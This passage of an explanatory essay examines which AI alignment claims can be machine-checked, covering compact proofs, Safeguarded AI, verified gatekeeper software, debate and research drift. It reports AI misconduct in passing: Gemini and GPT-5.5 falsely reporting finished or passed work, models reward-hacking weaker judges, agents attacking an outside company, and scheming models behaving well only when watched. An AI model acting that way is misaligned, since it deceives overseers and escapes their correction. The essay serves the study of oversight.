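In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, a broader result but for much smaller models. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. A computer can try all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, but each additional number in the input multiplies that total by 64, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs.

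Examining one of the models showed that it puts about 3.4 times as much attention on each number as on the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most attention. The other models behaved similarly. A proof can use this explanation to skip most of the inputs, but it must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

One proof shows that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because of how the model's calculation divides into parts. Other proofs use more of the explanation and avoid checking even those inputs one by one. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

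| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. But among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. So a better explanation of the mechanism allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. With a vague or mistaken explanation, the proof has to rely so heavily on worst-case assumptions that the guarantee can fall almost to zero. This makes the method a useful test of interpretability, and unlike the tests with planted flaws, it does not require knowing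 the right answer in advance.

The main obstacle is the small errors that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose 100 of these errors can each shift a result by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are random, they typically shift it by about 0.1 in total, because most of them cancel out. A proof has to allow for a shift of 1 unless it can show that they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, which would be easier but would not give a guarantee.

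Later work has extended the method to a few more kinds of model. Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. They proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, and their check ran three times as fast as trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of how a model works, but a threefold speedup on a toy task is far short of what a language model would require.

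*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) can handle larger models because it proves less. It tries to show that a finding about one input also holds for all nearby inputs, and extends the method to the outputs of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Nearby inputs are those reached by small changes to the numbers that represent the words, not by replacing one word with another. The bounds depend on a safety factor. Some were wrong with a factor of 1.5. Raising it to 2 produced no wrong bounds in 450 tests, but lowered the share of cases certified at one setting from 54% to 40%. This is good evidence that the bounds hold, but they are not proved in the usual sense because the factor was chosen by experiment.

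### Guaranteed safe AI

A robust network can still do harm, because the harm depends on what happens in the world after the network produces an output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving things about those effects too. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
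2. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect blood sugar, with a range for anything uncertain. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any one year to be below one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the system meets this requirement in every situation the world model allows.

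Critics object that nobody has an adequate formal model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model only has to be detailed enough for the specification and the setting. A model for an insulin pump, for example, can leave out the economy. Where the facts are uncertain, the world model can include more possibilities than will occur, or the verifier can use several world models at once. This reply is convincing for an insulin pump but not for a general-purpose assistant, whose advice can affect almost anything.

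Even in a narrow domain, the proof holds only within the world model it assumes. Suppose the proof bounds the chance of harm at one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. The overall bound is then slightly above 1%, and a better proof would barely lower it. Only experiments and experience can justify more confidence in the world model.

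This problem remains when an AI system learns the world model from data. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe, because errors in its observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models in a form that programs can analyse, and keep correcting them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and raise an alarm when they diverge, though the alarm may come too late.

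Harm is harder to specify than a blood sugar level. One option is to limit how much the system raises the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This allows for risks that exist anyway, but somebody still has to define a harmful outcome. A power company can define a blackout precisely, but nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's advice damaged a friendship.

Some specialists in formal verification add that formal work can be sloppy too. When two of them asked an early version of Google's Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting program, it rewrote the program correctly and then reported that the test had passed. A proof about software may also assume that the program always finishes or that the memory chip works as described, and either assumption can fail in practice. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program changes data it has no permission to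 touch by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory.

These specialists still think AI-written proofs are worth pursuing. They recommend more work on specifications and on hardening proof checkers. Engineers can also run a program and its formal version on the same inputs to see whether they behave alike. Such tests cannot rule out every mismatch, but they would have caught the rewritten sorting program.

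### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

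The programme has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) decided not to fund a team to develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs, because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in its updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million from that work to software tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority.

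The results so far are mostly groundwork. A project on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses, which it is now developing with companies. Other teams are building an open-source toolkit that AI agents would use to write models, specifications and proofs, while people would review the specifications. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the toolkit will work. But the new plan focuses on proving that AI outputs are correct, which is much more achievable than proving that a frontier model is safe.

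### Verified software around a model

The most practical near-term use of proof is probably to verify the ordinary software that controls what a model can do. Suppose a company lets an AI agent work with its files, but a small program must approve every request. Engineers could prove that the program never approves a request to send a confidential file outside the company, whatever the agent asks for and in whatever order. The proof does not depend on the model's weights, so it remains valid if the company installs a new model, even one that can tell when it is being tested or has a hidden goal.

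Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, has a formal version in Lean, with proofs that it refuses any request that no rule permits and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. Customers use a separate program written in another language, so Amazon checks that the two versions agree by running both on many random inputs.

Verified software can also prevent a hostile component from compromising the rest of a system. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that verified components are possible in principle. In one test, attackers given access to a helicopter's camera software could not break into its flight-control systems.

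In 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme put £22 million into eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce such proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. If AI makes the proofs easy enough to produce, engineers could verify far more of the software around a model than they can now.

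Such software can enforce only rules that engineers can state precisely. It can restrict whom an agent emails and which files the agent attaches, but it cannot guarantee that a permitted email is honest.

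## Which alignment claims have no machine check?

Verified software can stop an AI agent from sending a forbidden email. But a developer releasing a powerful model also wants to know that it has no hidden aims, and that the same safety training will also work on its successor. No program can currently confirm either claim. Sometimes the obstacle is cost, access or time, but some claims could not be fully checked on any budget.

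| Claim | What blocks a check | Would more money, access or time help? |
|---|---|---|
| This model has no hidden aims | It may behave well in every test and badly elsewhere | Not by testing alone, though better tools for inspecting models might |
| This method will work on more capable systems | Those systems do not exist yet | Yes, if the first failure does little harm |
| This threat model is the right one | The worst danger may be one nobody has thought of | Only in part |
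| This concept captures what we mean by honesty | A program has nothing to compare the concept with | No |
| This safety case is sound | Separate pieces of evidence may share a mistake | Only in part |

### Hidden aims and the rule of three

Testers cannot try every situation a model might meet, but they can put a limit on how often it fails. Suppose it fails in a share *p* of situations, and testers try *n* of them, chosen independently. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if *n* tests produce no failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about

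3/*n*.

If a model passes every test, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than about three divided by the number of tests, with 95% confidence. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 1 in 10,000. If people start 100 million conversations with the model every day, up to 10,000 of them could still go wrong. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

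The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the claim is about. If the 30,000 tests are rewordings of 100 scenarios, the effective number of tests may be closer to 100, which gives a limit of 3%. A model that would misuse control of a company's servers can pass any number of tests in which it controls nothing, and some models recognize tests. More money can buy more varied tests, but it is hard to give a model a realistic chance to do serious harm without risking that harm.

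In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system with bad aims could deliberately behave like one with good aims, and that nobody has a general way to verify what is going on inside. The first problem is a permanent limit on behavioural tests, since any finite set of good results fits both kinds of system. The second is due to missing knowledge, and a program could search for a hidden aim if researchers learned what one looks like in a network's weights.

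Two parts of the claim that a model has no hidden aims are already checkable: how often the model misbehaves in a stated set of situations, and how often an auditor finds aims that researchers have planted. Suppose an auditor finds half of all planted aims and never raises a false alarm. If that auditor examines a model and finds nothing, someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden aim should lower that estimate to about 5%. This assumes that natural aims are as easy to find as planted ones, which the audit cannot show.

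### Systems that do not exist yet

A developer can test a safety method on small models and then on larger ones, as Chen and colleagues did successfully. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, but a developer with enough computing power could do that now.

A claim about how an alignment method will affect the next model can be checked once that model is trained. The developer can publish a prediction before training begins and score it afterwards, as CASP does with predictions of protein structure. Several correct predictions in a row would be good evidence that the method's effect changes smoothly with capability.

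The remaining question is whether an alignment method will work on the first system able to deceive or overpower the people supervising it. A developer who waits to test the method on that system may find out too late. Yudkowsky expects a rapid gain in capability to break many safety measures at once. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers train systems continuously as their abilities grow, so a method never has to handle one enormous jump. If he is right, results from each model are useful evidence about the next. Blind predictions could gradually show which view is more accurate, but they can't rule out that safety measures will fail on the next model.

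### The right threat model

A threat model is an account of what could go wrong and how. For example, a company might decide that the main danger from its AI agents is that one will copy itself to an outside computer. Testers can check each step, such as whether an agent can get past the firewall and rent a machine to run on. One successful demonstration in a safe setting shows that the agent can do it.

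No test can show that an AI company's list of dangers is complete, because a tester has to look for something in particular. A company worried only about agents copying themselves might not have prepared for agents that attack an outside company during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Supporters of rival threat models can also predict smaller, earlier events, such as whether agents will start to hide mistakes from their supervisors, and see who is right. This helps to rank the dangers people have already listed. Christiano, who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, agrees that experience may not settle the larger question in time. He expects that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't have to correct a mistaken view to succeed commercially.

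### "Method X makes models honest"

This claim is too vague to test, but researchers can replace it with predictions that could fail. Here are five for an imaginary training method X.

| Prediction | What a program compares |
|---|---|
| The model is as accurate when a user hints at a preferred wrong answer as when there is no hint | Its answers with an answer key |
| Given an impossible programming task, it claims to have finished less than 1% of the time | Its report with the test results |
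| When asked about a habit that researchers planted, it admits the habit | Its answer with the training record |
| About 80% of the statements it calls 80% likely are true | Its stated confidence with the facts |
| The first four results hold after further training, on new questions from another team | The old scores with the new ones |

A method that passed all five would be valuable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. Reducing that rate to 1% would be a large improvement.

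But a model that says what it believes and a model that says whatever it expects a checker to confirm can both pass all five tests, because every test has an answer that somebody can look up. They would differ on questions that nobody can check, such as why a model really recommended a certain plan, or whether people would approve of the plan's consequences in ten years. Researchers can partly test for this difference by asking questions that look uncheckable but whose answers they secretly know, such as the result of an unpublished experiment. Such questions will become harder to find as models become more capable than their examiners. The five predictions therefore leave out honesty about things the examiners cannot find out for themselves, which is what they most need from a more capable system.

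The list also leaves out misleading selections of true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that framing can affect how people interpret accurate evidence. Researchers could add a sixth prediction about omissions, but they would first have to decide which omissions are dishonest. They would also have to decide whether a model is dishonest when it plays a villain in a story or keeps a company's secrets. As with formal statements in Lean, only people can judge whether a definition of honesty matches what they mean, and they may disagree.

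### A sound safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A program can rerun the cited experiments, recalculate the numbers and, if the argument is formal, check that the conclusion follows from the premises. People must still judge whether the premises are true and cover everything that matters, as they must for a proof about a world model.

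Bowkis and colleagues add that a safety case can be badly wrong even if each piece of evidence in it is correct. They imagine ten research papers that each find evidence that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). As an invented example, suppose the chance of scheming was 20% before the studies, and each study would miss a scheming model half the time. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss a scheming model is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, and ten reassuring results would lower the chance that the model is scheming to about 1 in 4,000.

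Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption about how models work, one that would make them all miss any scheming. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 40, a hundred times higher. Ten more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly change that chance.

Shared assumptions are a particular danger when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data. Auditors can map the dependencies they know about, and a program can recalculate the total risk from the map. Auditors can also test how well AI agents combine overlapping evidence by asking them to predict related events with known outcomes. But the map will omit any shared mistake that nobody has noticed.

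### Is good research easier to recognize than to produce?

People will have to judge whatever machines cannot check, and AI systems may soon produce far more alignment research for them to judge. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, expects this to be manageable because, as he writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, including alignment research. Christiano also thinks checking a solution is much easier than finding one in practically every field of research and development.

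Yudkowsky doubts that this holds for a plan powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI, because such a plan would rely on facts that people do not know. He compares it to showing the correct design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who would not understand why the air comes out cold. But that person could still switch on a working air conditioner and feel the cold air. The comparison supports his doubt only where nobody can safely try the plan first, which is the case he has in mind.

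John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people who hand alignment research to an AI system might not notice when the work had failed, so they would have no reason to ask for corrections. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, without knowing enough to see that this is impossible. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that his main disagreement with Christiano is over how easy verification is. A commenter on that post traces the belief that verification is easier to a class of problems called NP, in which a correct solution can be checked quickly, as with a completed sudoku but not a threat model.

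A reviewer of Wentworth's earlier post answers that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, because otherwise even a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone. This shows that Wentworth's view would be bad news for human research too, but not that the view is wrong.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three kinds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In the first, a number measures progress, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. In the second, which he calls normal science, researchers test hypotheses with experiments or mathematics. In the third, conceptual research, they rely mostly on reasoning, as in philosophy and forecasting. He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual research. The threat-model and honesty claims both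 depend heavily on conceptual research, so Wentworth's doubts apply most strongly to them.

Carlsmith also points out that people can evaluate the researcher as well as the research. If an AI system does reliable work where others can check it, they have some reason to trust it elsewhere, unless it is scheming and behaves well only where it might be caught misbehaving. He would automate experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. This is a sensible order, but a commenter on his essay notes that companies will still find progress in capabilities easier to measure, for example through revenue.

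Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written research could become harder to judge than human research on the same question. Suppose a draft has ten errors and reviewers can spot nine. Training the AI system to satisfy the reviewers removes those nine, leaving a paper that looks clean but still has the error they can't spot. AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

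Specialists can still catch serious errors, as the reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study did, but those reviewers had already worked on the same questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on problems where experts know the answer, and on research projects completed after a model's training data ends. Such tests would show how well people can recognize good research now, but not how well they could judge research that is beyond every expert.

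Even if Christiano is right that checking is much easier, alignment research could build up the same kind of backlog as mathematics.

### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to reduce the work this kind of judgment takes. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides who is right. Because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

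The judge may not have to read much either. If two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, the judge can ask each for the value at the halfway point. If they agree on that value, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. About 20 rounds of halving leave a single step to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a transcript a judge needs to inspect, and finds that even complex tasks can require very few human judgments. The result is a theorem about precisely defined problems, and a judge who has to decide whether an experiment is relevant may have no single step to check.

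The experimental results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debates corrected some false beliefs, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer. But guessing would give 50% accuracy, and with about 100 judges per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than that.

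Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges did not help significantly. When all the members of a panel were alike, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why debate helps some AI judges and not others. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the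 judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. One critique gave almost all the benefit, so a developer could save money by skipping the later rounds.

Their comparison was also fairer than Carro and colleagues' because the proposer could argue for its own best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) said its authors knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat this kind of honest advice from a frontier model with human judges. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not fill that gap because they assigned their adviser a side.

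Debate can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge about as reliable as before. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The small gain in peak accuracy matters less than avoiding the later collapse, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

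The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A 150-word limit stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections.

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could compare the judge's decisions with known answers. They hope that debate will also help with open-ended research and value judgments, where no such answers exist. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some of the smaller questions in a safety case, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, will still need judgment. They also say that current debate methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on the same assumptions, as in the example of the ten papers.

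## Does research drift toward what machines can verify?

A program can check some results in seconds, while experts can spend months on a claim about a model's hidden aims without reaching a clear answer. Researchers may respond by choosing questions whose answers a program can check, even when other questions matter more. This would be a case of the streetlight effect, which Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, describes as a bias that makes people search where looking is easier. The name comes from a joke about a man who lost his keys in the dark but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there.

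Ease is often a good reason to choose a question, though. Suppose a checkable question is worth 10 points to the world and takes 10 months, while an uncheckable one is worth 30 points and takes 15 months. The uncheckable question is the better choice because it yields 2 points a month rather than 1. If a new checker cuts the work on the checkable question to 2 months, its yield rises to 5 points a month and researchers should switch. If the checker cuts the work only to 8 months, the yield is 1.25 points a month and they should stay with the uncheckable question. A researcher who switches anyway, perhaps because journals accept checked results faster, does less valuable work in the same time.

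The claim to test is that researchers are shifting more effort to checkable questions than the value of the answers and the work required justify. Confirming this would require evidence that the share of checkable papers is growing. Experts would also have to rate a random sample of recent results and find that the checkable ones were worth less per month of work. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) suggests that AI's deepest effect may be on which ideas scientists choose to pursue, and that this effect is the least studied.

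### Why researchers might follow the checker

AI systems improve fastest on tasks with automatic scores. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei (2025) lists five properties that make a task suitable for this: people agree on what a good solution is, and the check is fast, can handle many solutions at once, closely tracks quality and can rank solutions from worse to better. Mathematics with a proof checker has most of these properties. Nutrition has almost none, because anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but testing whether it makes people healthier would take years.

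Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability at verifiable tasks. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks that are hard to verify struggle to become popular, so his evidence leaves out many of the tasks that would test his law. Developers can also train AI with scores from human or AI judges, as Falck and colleagues did with their replication agent. These scores are slower or less reliable, so Wei is probably right about which tasks are easier to train for, but developers can still train AI to do the others.

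The pressure toward machine-checkable results can also operate within mathematics. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, points out that AI companies can use a proof checker to check proofs for free, regardless of whether people can follow them. He expects AI systems to produce proofs too complicated for anyone to understand in a lifetime. This is a worried mathematician's prediction, and developers could choose to reward shorter or clearer proofs.

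Funding and careers can also push research toward what machines can verify. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes researchers starting with an AI tool and looking for problems that suit it. It calls this the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary known for relying on numbers during the Vietnam War. For example, the AI system MatterGen can propose materials with specified properties, but battery scientists first have to decide which property is holding batteries back.

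A field can drift toward checkable problems even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose half of its staff work in laboratories that study such problems. Those laboratories publish more, so they attract more money and grow by 10% a year, while the others stay the same size. After ten years, 72% of the field's staff would work on checkable problems.

Goodhart's law can then affect the whole field. The number of verified results is a reasonable sign of progress while researchers choose problems for other reasons. Once funding depends on that number, a laboratory can do better by solving five easy problems than one important one, and the number rises faster than knowledge. Tao's worry about counting solved mathematical problems is an example. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that such a decline is avoidable because it depends on how much effort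 verification takes, which AI could reduce, though this would help most with claims that AI can verify.

Filters can add to the drift by changing what people read. Suppose 100 checkable and 100 uncheckable papers appear each month, and ten in each group are worth reading. A program rejects 80 of the 90 weak checkable papers, leaving 20, half of them good. A reader with time for 20 papers will sensibly choose those and find ten good ones. The ten good uncheckable papers get no readers, and their authors have a reason to choose a different subject next time.

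### Gems and genes

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) provides the best experimental evidence, though on a slightly different problem. It studies what happens when everyone knows about one fairly good option. In its model, researchers choose projects in two rounds. After the first, everyone learns the value of every project that somebody tried. Several researchers can choose the same project, and each receives its full value.

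One of their numerical examples has five researchers and five projects. An unknown project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, for an average of 3.6. Suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. The table gives the average earnings over both rounds, calculated from these numbers.

| Researchers who test a new project in round one | Earnings of each tester | Earnings of each of the others | Group total |
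|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.0 | 60 |
| One | 11.4 | 13.8 | 67 |
| Four, each testing a different project | 14.9 | 17.3 | 77 |

Nobody wants to be the only tester, because a lone tester would earn 11.4 instead of 12. All five would earn more if four tested new projects, but each of those four would earn even more by leaving the testing to the others. So they all take the known project and never find one worth 15. If they had known nothing at the start, they would have tried all five projects and earned an average total of 73.

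Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who played in groups of five. Each group searched five mountains for topazes, rubies and diamonds, in increasing order of value. Showing players the location of a ruby reduced the group's earnings by about 5% and its chance of finding a diamond by 56%, compared with showing them nothing. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect. When only one player could profit from each mountain, revealing a ruby no longer made a significant difference. The researchers controlled what players saw, so this is good evidence of causation, at least in a simple game.

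They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. A 1982 study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and the gene APOA1. Researchers concentrated on that gene and did not identify the true cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, found only weak links, so scientists searched more widely and identified the cause in 1991.

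A working paper that has not been peer reviewed found that, across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019 than those with only weak leads. It gives the difference as 16 percentage points in its summary but 11 in its main results. It also gives two figures for the average delay, 2.8 and 1.7 years, and two for the number of diseases, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

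A disease with a moderate early lead might have no single gene with a large effect. To address such problems, Hoelzemann and colleagues focused on human genes that scientists can study cheaply in mice. They compared diseases by how many of these genes happened to be moderately promising. Diseases with more such genes again had fewer breakthroughs and longer delays. This strengthens the case for a causal effect, but the comparison cannot fully rule out that diseases with many moderately important genes are harder to explain.

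The mouse data are more relevant to checkability. Human genes with a mouse counterpart appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier than those without one, and were about 27% more likely to have been studied before 2000. So researchers seem to start with what is easy to test. That order may be sensible, and genes shared with mice may also be more important on average. Neither the game nor the gene study tested whether easy checking draws people away from more valuable questions.

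### Do AI tools narrow the range of topics?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on research topics, covering 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to identify 310,957 papers (0.75%) that applied AI. They used another model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each sample of papers to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

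Individual scientists had good reasons to use AI. Compared with those who didn't use it, those who did published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues found similar advantages when they compared researchers at similar early career stages, but more ambitious researchers may still have been quicker to adopt AI.

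Of the explanations examined for where scientists used AI, data availability seemed to matter most. A topic's funding priority had almost no relation to AI use, which is evidence against funders being the main cause in these fields. Abundant data also doesn't necessarily make results easy to check. A hospital may have millions of patient records and still be unable to tell whether a treatment caused an improvement.

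Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Their measure compares papers that use AI with other papers, so it does not show that 4.63% of topics disappeared or that science as a whole became narrower. Whether science narrowed depends on what the AI users would otherwise have studied. Most of the study period also predates modern language models. Several papers that warn about AI narrowing science cite this study, so they add little independent evidence.

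### Which parts of mathematics grew

Hao and colleagues left out mathematics, where proof assistants should have the strongest effect. Nee and colleagues compared the number of new papers in 30 branches of mathematics in the first eight months of 2025 and of 2026, counting each paper only in its main branch. The total rose by 33.3%, and 29 of the 30 branches grew. Combinatorics, which studies finite arrangements such as networks, grew by 57.4%, the fastest rate among the larger branches. Its share of all papers rose from about 10.2% to 12.1%.

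This fits the idea of drift, because a program can easily check many examples and counterexamples in combinatorics. Nee and colleagues predict faster growth where results are easy to check, but they did not test whether that explains the difference between branches. Combinatorics also has many problems that newcomers can understand, including many that Erdős left. If AI has cut the time needed to write a combinatorics paper, the number of papers could grow without any mathematician moving into the subject.

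An annual repeat of Salunkhe and colleagues' survey of machine learning conference papers would show whether papers that nobody can rerun are becoming rarer. Someone would still have to judge whether the field is giving up important questions.

### If AI agents took only scored alignment problems

In alignment, fast progress on measured failures could hide a lack of progress on everything else. Suppose a model is safe to release only if it avoids known failures, such as deceiving users, and has no hidden aims. If these conditions have independent chances of 90% and 60%, the chance that the model is safe is 54%. AI agents that raised the first figure to 99% would increase the overall chance only to about 59%. Raising the second figure to 80% would increase it to 72%, but no program could score an agent's work on that.

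Whether research drifts toward what machines can verify depends on what researchers do with the time AI agents save them. Suppose 60 of 100 alignment researchers work on problems that machines can score and 40 work on unscored ones, and agents take over most of the scored work. If all 60 move to unscored problems, 100 people will work on those problems. But if half of the 40 leave to run agents because that work produces more results, only 20 will remain. The number of published papers could rise in either case, so a developer could not tell which had happened by counting them.

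There is some evidence of pressure to choose research that machines can verify, but no evidence yet that research is drifting that way. Wen's and Chen's teams had more success using agents on scored problems than Kirgis and colleagues did on open-ended questions, so a laboratory that wants quick results has a reason to give its agents scored problems. But Wen's and Chen's teams needed scores to run their experiments, so their choice of problems does not show what other alignment researchers are choosing. Evidence of drift would have to come from records of how laboratories divide their staff and computing budgets each year.

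### The case for following the score

Scores have also opened new areas to research. After CASP's scores showed that AlphaFold worked, researchers could use it to predict the shapes of many little-studied proteins. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite AlphaFold as an example of AI helping scientists search beyond the known data.

Work on checkable problems can also help with unscored ones. An auditor who learns to find planted flaws may develop a tool that later exposes a natural one. Hao and colleagues accept that concentrating on fewer topics may help scientists replicate results and turn them into practical solutions. They also found that the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground on average than those citing other papers. So individual AI papers do not seem to lead to narrower work, even though AI papers as a group are more concentrated.

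*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) points out that the evidence of narrowing comes from current tools. More capable systems might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. This is plausible, but a developer would have to ask for variety and need a way to recognize when it is useful.

AI should also free human time, and there are signs that it does. In Hao and colleagues' study, teams that used AI had 1.33 fewer members on average, and 31% fewer junior scientists. The study does not show whether the scientists who would otherwise have joined these teams worked on neglected questions or never got research jobs.

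### Remedies

Funders could reserve money for questions that have no automatic score. In the five-researcher example, a grant of 1.5 to anyone who tests a new project that nobody else has chosen is enough to persuade four of them to do so. The grants cost 6 and raise the group's earnings by 17. Real funders do not know these values in advance, so expert panels would have to choose the projects, which would take more of their already scarce time. Applicants might also claim that ordinary projects have no automatic score in order to qualify. Even so, a modest reserve makes sense in alignment, where some of the most important claims have no machine check.

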